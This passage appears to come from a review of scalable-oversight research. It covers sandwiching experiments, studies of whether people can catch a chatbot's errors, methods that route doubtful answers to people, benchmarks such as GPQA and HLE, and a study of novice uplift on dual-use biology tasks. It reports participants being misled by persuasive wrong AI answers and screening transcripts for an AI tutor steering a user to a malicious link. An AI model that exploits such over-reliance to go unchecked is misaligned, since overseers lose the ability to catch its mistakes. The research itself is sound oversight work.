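A worse problem is that the combined vote was overconfident. Bowman and colleagues looked at the questions on which it reached its maximum confidence of 99%. It was right on 88% of the 89 such questions about the stories and 81% of the 84 such exam questions. About 16 of its 22 mistakes on the exam questions were therefore made with near certainty, and someone who rechecked only the doubtful answers would have missed roughly three-quarters of the errors.

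The researchers' method of combining votes helps to explain this. They multiplied the probabilities that the four participants gave to each option, which treats the participants' judgments as independent. If four people choose the same option with only 60% confidence each, the combined confidence is above 99%. But all four had consulted the same assistant, so one persuasive mistake by the assistant could be counted four times.

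According to their notes, participants working on the exam questions came to trust the assistant on facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked it for definitions before mentioning the question, or asked whether each answer option was true or false, resetting it between options. For the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text to check whether these were real.

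Cross-examining the assistant did not always protect participants from being misled. Bowman and colleagues include, as an example of misleading arguments, a conversation in which a participant asked which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. The assistant ranked authoritarian leadership second in one reply and last in another, but both replies put a more democratic style first, and the participant chose that answer.

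### Departures from the design

Among other simplifications to the protocol, Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. They regard success under this restriction as nearly as good as success in the full design, because a person and a model that reliably answer correctly together could produce the data for retraining.

No experts took part either. Participants were scored against the answers supplied with the two question sets, which is reasonable for multiple choice but leaves the expert side of the comparison weak. The 93.5% for the stories is the score of people who read them without a time limit. The 90% for the exam questions is only a guess by their compilers at what a committee of experts would score, so the gap between the assisted participants and real experts on MMLU is unknown.

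The researchers also removed one high scorer from each task. They could not entirely rule out cheating but thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Removing people for doing well alone lowers the unassisted baseline and so exaggerates the benefit of the assistant, but the effect is limited. With all five participants included, the unassisted averages would have been about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the stories, still well below the assisted averages of 75% and 77%. The larger problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the removals made the experiment less likely to show cases in which the assistant doesn't help.

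The most serious departure was that participants saw the correct answer after every question. Bowman and colleagues did this so that participants would notice which strategies worked and try more of them. But the feedback meant that participants didn't have to work out for themselves when a method was reliable enough to trust, as they would in a true sandwich.

The feedback seems to have taught participants little that raised their scores. Between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, two of the four participants on MMLU and three of the four on QuALITY improved, and the average gain was 0.7%. Feedback is therefore unlikely to have produced the ten-point lead, although participants could have learned the most useful lessons in the first few questions, which this comparison would miss. The feedback may have affected confidence more than accuracy. Participants could see how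 often the assistant misled them, and they had already read in the instructions for the stories that its own answers would be right less than three-quarters of the time. The calibration errors in the table are therefore probably lower than they would be in ordinary use.

### Did participants oversee the assistant or fill in its gaps?

Bowman and colleagues suggested that people did well partly because they questioned the assistant, compared its replies and used their own judgement. Recchia and colleagues went back to the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, more questioning was associated with worse answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8, and each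 extra message was associated with 15% lower odds. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

Recchia and colleagues propose that participants may have followed a simpler strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the assistant told them. A rough calculation shows that this could explain the 75% that participants scored with the assistant. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If that person instead defers on the other 57% of questions to an assistant that is right 57% of the time, the total is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%.

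The close match depends on doubtful assumptions. People can't always tell whether they know an answer, and the questions they can answer are probably easier for the assistant too, so it would score lower on the rest. Both problems would put the strategy's result below 75%, and questioning the assistant could then account for some of the gain. We can't tell from the message counts whether questioning helped, because people naturally ask more about questions they find hard, so long conversations could go with wrong answers even if every extra message helped. Having participants answer each question before the conversation would have shown what they already knew, but they answered different questions with and without the assistant.

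On the stories, by contrast, participants sent 4.5 messages on average whether they were right or wrong, and the second set of data showed no clear relationship between messages and accuracy either. The same calculation predicts about 72% accuracy for the stories, five points lower than participants achieved. That gap is weak evidence with only 100 questions, but there is good reason to expect questioning the assistant to help here. A participant who doubted the assistant could ask for a quotation and find it in the text within seconds, whereas someone unsure about a point of contract law could only ask the assistant again.

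The 2022 result still shows that people with a mediocre assistant outscored both the assistant and themselves working alone, on two tasks that fit the design. The evidence that they did this by overseeing the assistant is fairly good for the stories and weak for the exam questions. Bowman and colleagues did not claim that plain conversation would be enough to supervise more capable systems.

The distinction matters more as AI improves. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the AI is right on a share q of the questions, the person can beat the AI alone by k(1 − q) by answering when sure and deferring to it otherwise. This assumes the AI is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. When k is 43%, the gain is 18 percentage points if the AI is right 57% of the time and 2 points if it is right 95% of the time.

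## Checking a stronger AI compared with simply accepting its answers

Someone who knows few of the answers can score higher than a strong AI only by noticing when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on whether people can do this with an AI that is right three times out of four. To do better than simply accepting its answers, people had to score above 75%, the deference baseline.

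### Questioning a chatbot that is usually right

In the first experiment, the 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5 for a median of about seven minutes per question. Their instructions included the tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful. They still scored 71%, and the four-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

Each participant received one wrong answer from the chatbot, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) still ended up right on that question. The overall score implies that they also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions that the chatbot had right. They were about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. Under the break-even rule, they would need to be three times as likely when the AI is right 75% of the time.

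Even the 38% is generous. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and sorted them by what had happened:

| Why the participant ended up right | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Found contradictions in the chatbot's replies, pieced the answer together from them, or both | 40 |
| The chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation | 20 |
| Learned nothing useful | 6 |
| Apparently entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
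| Asked an outside source, against the rules | 1 |
| Already knew the answer | 1 |

Questioning the chatbot clearly led to success in only 40 of the 192 cases, about one in five. Many of those successes depended on the chatbot contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

Half the participants first read two arguments written by the chatbot, one for each option. Considering the opposite view is an established remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. These participants scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference was not reliable in the planned analysis. In a later, exploratory analysis, they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, with no sign of a matching loss on the rest. If the whole four-point difference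 came from the quarter of questions the chatbot got wrong, the improvement on those questions would be about 16 points. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same improvement on the questions it gets wrong would raise the overall score by less than one point.

The arguments also made participants more cautious. On average, someone who began at 50% would have moved to about 74% confidence in the chatbot's answer after reading both arguments and talking to it, compared with 83% without the arguments. This caution worsened their Brier scores, because people score better by confidently trusting the chatbot when it is usually right.

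Recchia and colleagues also tried to transfer the participants' skill to GPT-3.5. For each participant, they showed the model one conversation, told it to imitate the questioning, and gave it 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. No participant's approach raised its score by the ten points the researchers were looking for. The highest score, 84.9%, came from imitating a participant who had held unusually long conversations. The researchers suspect that the length gave the model more room to reconsider, much as asking a model to reason step by step does.

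### Twenty minutes of web research

It is hard to judge a chatbot's answers in seven minutes with nothing to check them against, so the second experiment gave people better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK through the job site Upwork, choosing people who had done a small version of the task with adequate care. The freelancers earned $17.50 for each of 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The researchers had reworded published questions and made sure that a Google search for the new wording did not bring up the original.

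Participants gave a probability for each question before and after reading a reasoned answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without other AI tools. Researchers call this design open consultancy, because the AI argues for the answer it chooses. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote, which were meant to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

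The group with this guidance scored 73%, compared with 74% for the group without it. Neither group beat the 75% they could have scored by doing no work. In the first of two recruitment waves, the guided group did slightly worse, 72% against 74%, and the second wave showed no reliable difference.

One of the Lojban questions shows why the guidance could be useless. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in only one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second. GPT-4 explained that *klaku* means to cry and *krixa* to scream, and chose the first. Two of its six research questions were about the exact meanings of those words, which participants needed to know. The others were about the phrases for "at the funeral" and "can only", better wordings and idioms. Both options contained the same phrases, so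 this research could hardly help participants choose between them.

Experts who reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought that 28 of its 72 research questions would steer a non-expert in a helpful direction. For Lojban, they thought 4 of 18 would. Only about half of the research questions that GPT-4 had labelled high priority were judged helpful.

Irrelevant research can also do harm. A participant who looks up the Lojban for "funeral" and finds that GPT-4 translated it correctly has learned nothing about which option is right, but may well trust the rest of the answer more. Recchia and colleagues think something like this happened. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong and even in the second wave, which paid $15 per correct answer. The paper charts this rise without stating its size, but does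 report that participants' odds on GPT-4's answer rose by roughly twice as large a factor when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

The first experiment found a similar shift after people talked with the chatbot but did no web research. Someone who began at 50% confidence in the chatbot's answer would have ended, on average, at about 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. Questioning the chatbot therefore made people considerably more confident in its wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones.

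Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise after research to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but web pages may mislead beginners on the same questions that mislead GPT-4. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare people who had seen the wrong answer with a sizable group who researched the same questions without seeing it.

Only ten people did the task without any AI. They averaged 73%, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the groups that saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had the AI, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the wider spread is what one would expect if reading the AI's answer first helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest.

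### Leaving people only the doubtful answers

Researchers can accept the AI's answer when its confidence is high and ask people only about the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot had given to real users. The answer key was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers on whether each sentence was accurate.

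The AI in this study was a fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They measured its confidence as the share of remaining runs that gave the most common verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no special skill at fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

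Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the people's vote. The vote decided 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the vote 71.3%. An 11-point advantage on 15% of the sentences adds about 1.6 points overall, consistent with the combined score of 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off and measured the result on the same sentences, which probably overstates the gain a little, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

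They then tested nine kinds of AI help on the doubtful sentences, each with its own group of about 70 people, alongside a group with no help. The table compares three of the ten groups by how often individuals were right:

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
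| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right but was among the most harmful options when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Search results with quotations were the only help that reliably raised accuracy overall. People had to draw their own conclusions from them, so a wrong conclusion by the AI couldn't mislead them. Showing two opposing AI arguments prevented over-reliance but left accuracy at 64.9%, perhaps because people had twice as much text as any other group and stopped reading it.

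When several people voted with the help of search results and quotations, they were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and the combined score rose to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since that round was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round, people with no help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. In that round, quotations made no reliable difference, and accuracy fell when people saw the AI's full output and its confidence.

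The approach had a much smaller effect in a broader test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, used 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered expert science, puzzles, long stories and factual searches, and some asked participants to judge from a transcript whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The 420 participants, again recruited online, could search the web and consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

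The researchers set their cut-offs on 40% of the questions and measured the results on the other 60%, a stricter procedure than Jain and colleagues'. They left out one source on which the AI was almost always right. On the 952 test questions that remained, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the people's majority vote scored 49.9%. The best combination scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which could be due to chance in a study of this size.

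Better routing of questions between people and the AI could not have made a large difference either. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have brought the score to about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the transcripts of suspicious behaviour, it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. People also had the most to add on these transcripts. In one set, they caught attempts to coax personal details out of a user, while the AI caught technical threats such as disguised links.

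Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. One was to show people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Almost all of the reliable gain came on questions the AI answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance.

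The other method had GPT-5-mini break a question into about nine smaller ones, answer those it was confident about, leave the rest to people, and combine the results into a final answer. This seemed to work on a handful of questions that need several separate facts, but it got all 17 of the suspicious transcripts in the test wrong. In one, a tutor was steering a user towards a malicious link, and the model broke the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor had a hidden motive.

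### What earlier experiments found

These disappointing results are consistent with earlier research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared.

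On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than either alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

Two of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues describe came from the same research team and used an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Because the AI was equally accurate in both experiments, the break-even ratio was the same, and only the people looking at birds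 exceeded it.

This helps to explain why Jain and colleagues succeeded with an AI that was better than people overall. People were better on the sentences passed to them. But in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments divided the work in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations and statements of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

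Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and argue that the average is too pessimistic. Participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 papers behind it. When people saw AI explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback they did better by 0.3, though the uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so the difference may come from something else about the studies. If feedback is the cause, people are likely to benefit less from AI advice on questions that never get a decisive answer.

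### Three reasons checking can fail

People who check an AI's answers and still score lower than the AI alone may be unable to spot its errors. They may have some ability to spot them, but too little to improve on an AI that accurate. Or they may not have tried hard enough. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

The people in these experiments had some ability to spot errors. In Xu and colleagues' study, those who saw the AI's two most likely answers adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong. But when they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 29% of the time.

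More of the results arise because people weren't skilled enough at checking to improve on an AI as accurate as the one they used. Participants who questioned GPT-3.5 were twice as likely to depart from its wrong answers as from its right ones, which would have been enough to do better than simply accepting the answers of an AI that was right 60% of the time. Jain and colleagues' method takes advantage of this by sending people the doubtful cases. Among people who saw search results and quotations, 64% of judgements went against the AI's verdict when it was wrong and 21% when it was right, a ratio of about 3. They needed a ratio of only 1.5 on the doubtful sentences, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time, but would have needed about 7 across all the sentences. The method doesn't make people better at checking, but it lowers the ratio they need. Current models are more accurate than the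 ones in these experiments, which raises that ratio again wherever their remaining errors are hard to locate.

The evidence on effort comes from offering people more money. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and this made no difference. The incentive was weak because the bonus depended on how well an AI later did by copying their questioning. The second experiment offered a much stronger incentive of $15 per correct answer, yet the group without guidance scored 74% in both waves.

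Jain and colleagues offered some groups double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Overall accuracy hardly changed. On the sentences the AI got wrong, people working without AI improved from 61% to 67%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The bonus may have made them a little more careful, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than people without help.

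Effort may still matter. Recchia and colleagues allowed people in the second wave to spend more than 20 minutes on a question, but few did, so nobody knows what two hours would have achieved. The two people who scored 90% and 88% without AI may have worked harder than the others or been better at searching. The researchers trained a later model, GPT-4o, on 72 recordings of how those two did their research, but it answered new questions no better than when they asked it directly.

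## Expert-written questions that a web search cannot answer

In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, the ten people who worked with web search but without AI scored 73% on two-option questions. If they guessed whenever they were stuck, they must have known or found about 46% of the answers themselves. Researchers who want a wider competence gap use search-resistant questions, which skilled non-experts usually get wrong even with full access to the web.

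The best-known collection is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein, Hou and colleagues write in *Dataset Card for GPQA* that they built it mainly for experiments in scalable oversight. They hoped that questions that were hard for both skilled non-experts and the AI of the time would allow realistic tests of how people can get truthful answers from systems that know more than they do.

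### Writing and testing a search-resistant question

Experts wrote each GPQA question and its answer key. Other experts in the same field, who had PhDs or were working towards them, then tried the question. Their score shows how often people with the right training reach the writer's answer. Experts from other fields also tried it, for example a physicist answering a chemistry question, and they could use the web freely. Their score shows how far general scientific ability and a search engine can get someone.

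Experts in a question's field scored 65%, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. Non-experts scored 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Random guessing would score 25% on average. If people guessed whenever they were stuck, the non-experts knew or found the answer to about 12% of the questions, and the experts to about 53%.

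Expert and non-expert scores are hard to interpret separately. A question that everyone fails may be difficult or ambiguous, or its answer key may be wrong, while one that everyone answers correctly shows no competence gap. The most useful questions are those that experts get right and non-experts get wrong, and a subset called GPQA Diamond keeps only those. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026), a question qualified if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. That left 198 questions, 44% of the full set.

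Because the rule selects questions by how the checkers did, their scores on Diamond are a poor guide to how new people would do. Suppose three non-experts try a question that people like them get right half the time. There is a 50% chance that at least two of them will fail, which makes the question look search-resistant, but a new group would still get it right half the time. Luck can raise the experts' scores, since two experts who are both guessing have a 1 in 16 chance of both being right. New non-experts would therefore probably score higher on Diamond than the original ones did, and new experts lower.

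The figures of 65% and 34% describe all 448 GPQA questions, but Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, applies them to the 198 in Diamond. Anyone who uses Diamond in an experiment on reliance needs to measure a new unassisted baseline.

### Questions chosen because AI got them wrong

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a larger set of questions that was filtered differently. The non-profit Center for AI Safety created it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. The exam's 2,500 questions cover more than 100 subjects and are either multiple-choice or short-answer. According to the research group Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

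HLE's organisers tested every question on leading AI models and rejected any that an AI could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). Human experts then reviewed the remaining questions, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper about another benchmark. When HLE came out in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its stronger model o1 scored 8%. These scores were low partly because the filter had removed the questions that the models of the day could answer, so they are weak evidence of how hard the questions are for a person with a search engine.

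*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced HLE, says its creators intended it to resist quick web searches. They tested for this partly with AI. According to an update in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), they flagged questions that a model answered correctly with search tools but incorrectly without them, then reviewed these by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web. This method misses any question whose answer a person could find online but the model could not.

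Current models still gain from having tools. R&D World (2026) collected these HLE scores from the developers' own reports in June 2026:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |

Some of the gain probably comes from running code rather than searching. But whether a web search can answer a question also depends on who is searching. GPQA's non-experts had a browser and about half an hour. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, hugobowne's web page of notes on the benchmark, Anthropic let Mythos Preview search the web, fetch pages and run code using up to three million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

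### What higher AI scores do to these experiments

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the set came out, only five points more than the non-experts. The GPQA paper, as quoted by Belshaw on a blog, said the questions were hard enough for oversight research on future models "significantly more capable" than the best public ones. Such models now exist. OpenAI reported 93.2% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-5.2 Pro without tools, and by October 2026 Artificial Analysis had measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

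This undermines the use of GPQA for sandwiching, which needs experts who are more capable than the AI. Researchers now have only an answer key in place of those experts. They can still use it to score participants, because the writer and two other experts agree on each Diamond answer, which makes it more reliable than any one expert's opinion.

It also leaves non-experts almost no way to improve on the AI. If they guess among the other three options after rejecting an answer, they would have to be 78 times as likely to reject GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers as its right ones to break even.

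There are also too few errors to study. GPT-6 Astra gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key. At half an hour per question, a participant working through all of Diamond would take about 100 hours to see seven wrong answers. The questions are probably as hard as ever for an unaided non-expert, so researchers can still use GPQA with an older model, or have a strong model argue for wrong answers. But the results would describe people using worse advice than a current chatbot gives.

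AI models get many HLE questions wrong. In August 2026 the top score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was 55.5%, from Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 questions that need no images, which leaves about 960 wrong answers. Many HLE questions have no list of options, so a non-expert who correctly rejects the AI's answer will rarely find the right one, and final accuracy will barely reflect that good judgement. An experiment with such questions should record whether people accept each answer as well as what they finally submit.

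Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and HLE as legacy evaluations. The company's main index uses a 1,000-question selection called HLE-Diamond instead.

### Novices with several AI models and up to 13 hours

Neither question set alone shows what non-experts do when they have AI help and plenty of time. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied this with 57 biology novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They wanted to know how much AI improves novices' performance on biology problems that normally require training, because such knowledge can do harm as well as good. Anthropic had run long trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in 2025, but Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually tested one model at a time and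 had as few as eight to ten participants.

The 57 people formed two cohorts. Ten, mostly with backgrounds outside science such as English, film and communications, answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months. They alternated between working with AI and with the web only, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program in Python, and worked on long coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two conditions, usually for a single task.

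In the web-only condition, participants could use any ordinary source but no language models. They had to search with Google's "Web" tab, because the normal results page can include an AI-written summary. GPQA measured its non-experts in 2023, and a researcher who wants a comparable baseline today has to exclude these summaries.

In the AI condition, participants could choose among Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, with Claude Opus 4 added midway. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web. The time limit was 90 minutes per question for most of the multiple-choice sets, four hours for HLE and 13 hours for the longest task.

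Every half hour, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. The researchers running the sessions had answer keys only for HLE and another public set, LAB-Bench, and did not see results until data collection ended, so on most questions they could not give hints or tell participants how they were doing.

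The platform logged participants' messages to the AI models, but it could not detect whether people in the web-only condition used a chatbot elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues thought this unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were on site and were paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. Being paid this way also gave them little financial reason to work hard for a right answer.

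### Accuracy with and without AI

After adjusting for differences between people and questions, Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. They write in the abstract that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 5 to 95, or about 0.05. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%. The odds ratio would overstate the change in accuracy even more on easier questions, where 4.16 would take someone from 50% to about 81%, or about 1.6 times.

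The scores are so low partly because three of the sets require participants to pick out every correct statement from a list, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a question has five statements and someone judges each one independently, a score of 5% corresponds to getting about 55% of the statements right, which is hardly better than guessing. A score of 28% corresponds to about 77%. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements each answer would have to add or drop to be correct, and by this measure novices with AI were closer to the right answer at every checkpoint.

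AI help raised scores on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long task for which every participant received the key research paper at the start. The web-only group scored 58% on this task and the AI group 53%, with no reliable difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper meant participants had to read for information rather than search for it. If so, much of the AI's value on the other tasks came from finding and summarising information that novices could not find themselves.

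The cohorts were so small that one person could change some results. On one coding task, novices with AI scored 78% and novices without it scored 17%, which would match seven successes out of nine and one out of six, given about 15 participants per task. All the novice data on the multiple-choice sets came from the same ten people, with one or two participants per question. Zhang and colleagues also relied on participants to report their own backgrounds, and one person in the web-only condition mentioned past laboratory work in their notes.

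### Comparisons with experts and with the AI alone

The table gives the scores that Zhang and colleagues state for five of the sets. The first three use the choose-every-correct-statement format.

| Question set | Novices, web only | Novices with AI | Experts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | not stated |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
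| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not stated | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | not stated | 42.2% | not stated | 60.5% |
| HLE | not stated | 27.8% | none | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could not use language models or consult colleagues. It is unknown how the experts would have done with another hour or with the same AI.

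The novices may also have had a different question format from the models and experts. Zhang and colleagues list LAB-Bench as a choose-one test, yet they describe the models and experts as answering questions in which more than one statement could be correct. If the novices had the easier choose-one version, the comparison on that set favours them. The result still shows that people with very little training can submit better answers than experts who work quickly without AI, but not that they have acquired an expert's ability to judge an answer.

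On most question sets, the best model working alone beat the novices who used AI, even though it answered from a single prompt and no one checked or refined the result. On the molecular biology set, the AI alone scored 49%, the experts 33% and the novices with AI 25%. Most participants had asked a model directly for answers at some point, so many probably saw a right answer and submitted something else.

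Part of the explanation is that it is hard to beat the deference baseline, but these novices also had to choose which of several AIs to defer to. In about half of the cases Zhang and colleagues analysed, participants doubted which model's answer was more accurate. One participant described searching elsewhere to settle a contradiction between two models. People without training can tell that two answers conflict, but they have little basis for choosing between them.

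The way people asked also mattered. One participant noticed that a model's answers changed depending on whether it was given the answer options along with the question. The same participant found it misleading that the model picked the best matches instead of every correct option. On a question where missing one statement loses the whole mark, this could lead a good model to a wrong answer even when it had the relevant knowledge.

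Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, and suggest that under-reliance may explain part of the shortfall. That is plausible for the question sets where the AI was strong. People may also defer more on questions where the models agree, and those questions are probably easier.

HLE was the exception. Novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that working back and forth with an AI is especially valuable on open-ended questions, but the evidence is thin. Participants attempted only 18 HLE questions, with one person on each, and five right answers out of 18 would give 27.8%. The standard error on that score is about 11 points, so the seven-point lead could easily be due to chance.

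### Confidence and checking

Novices with AI were more confident than the web-only group at every checkpoint. Their accuracy also rose with time on most of the sets, while the web-only group's stayed about the same. Unlike a single final rating, the half-hourly ratings can show whether confidence grew with accuracy or without it. Later checkpoints are harder to interpret because they leave out people who had already finished the question, and those still working after an hour were probably the ones who found it hard.

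Both groups were substantially overconfident. When participants said they were 100% confident, the AI group scored about 45% and the web-only group about 35%. The AI group was more accurate at every confidence level above 40%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was better calibrated.

That conclusion is right about answers given with the same stated confidence, but it doesn't follow that the AI group was less overconfident overall. Its ratings were concentrated between 90 and 100, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is very large, while the web-only group's ratings were more spread out. A group can be more accurate at each level of confidence and still have a larger average gap if it uses the highest levels far more often.

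Participants had to choose every correct statement, which may account for some of the overconfidence in both groups. Someone who is 90% sure about each of five statements should be only 59% sure of the whole answer, but people tend not to multiply the probabilities. Some participants may have reported their confidence in each statement as their confidence in the full answer.

Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of participants tried to verify the AI's output. They had a language model read participants' notes and mark whether each person mentioned cross-checking at least once, so the figure does not show how often or how well people checked. The percentage equals 64 out of 77 and doesn't match any whole number out of 57, which suggests that the analysis counted some people more than once. Checking was still common, but the AI group's most confident answers were wrong more than half the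 time.

### When published questions leak

A question can resist web search only while its answer is not online, and answers are hard to keep offline when other researchers can download the question set. Rein and colleagues ask people not to post GPQA examples as text or images, to reduce the risk that AI developers will include them in training data. HLE has the same problem on a larger scale. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of HLE, along with blogs and papers that discuss it, so an AI that searches the web may get an inflated score.

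AI developers and benchmark creators can limit this. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with tools, it blocked sites known to discuss HLE, according to hugobowne's notes. Another Claude model then read all the transcripts and flagged any answer that seemed to come from such a site, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. HLE's creators also keep some questions private, according to Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably learned the public answers.

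In an experiment on reliance, leaking answers to the AI raises the deference baseline, the score participants would get by always following its advice. Participants may then appear to under-rely on advice that is right only because the answer leaked. A participant with only web search who happens to find the answer key appears to be a highly skilled researcher.

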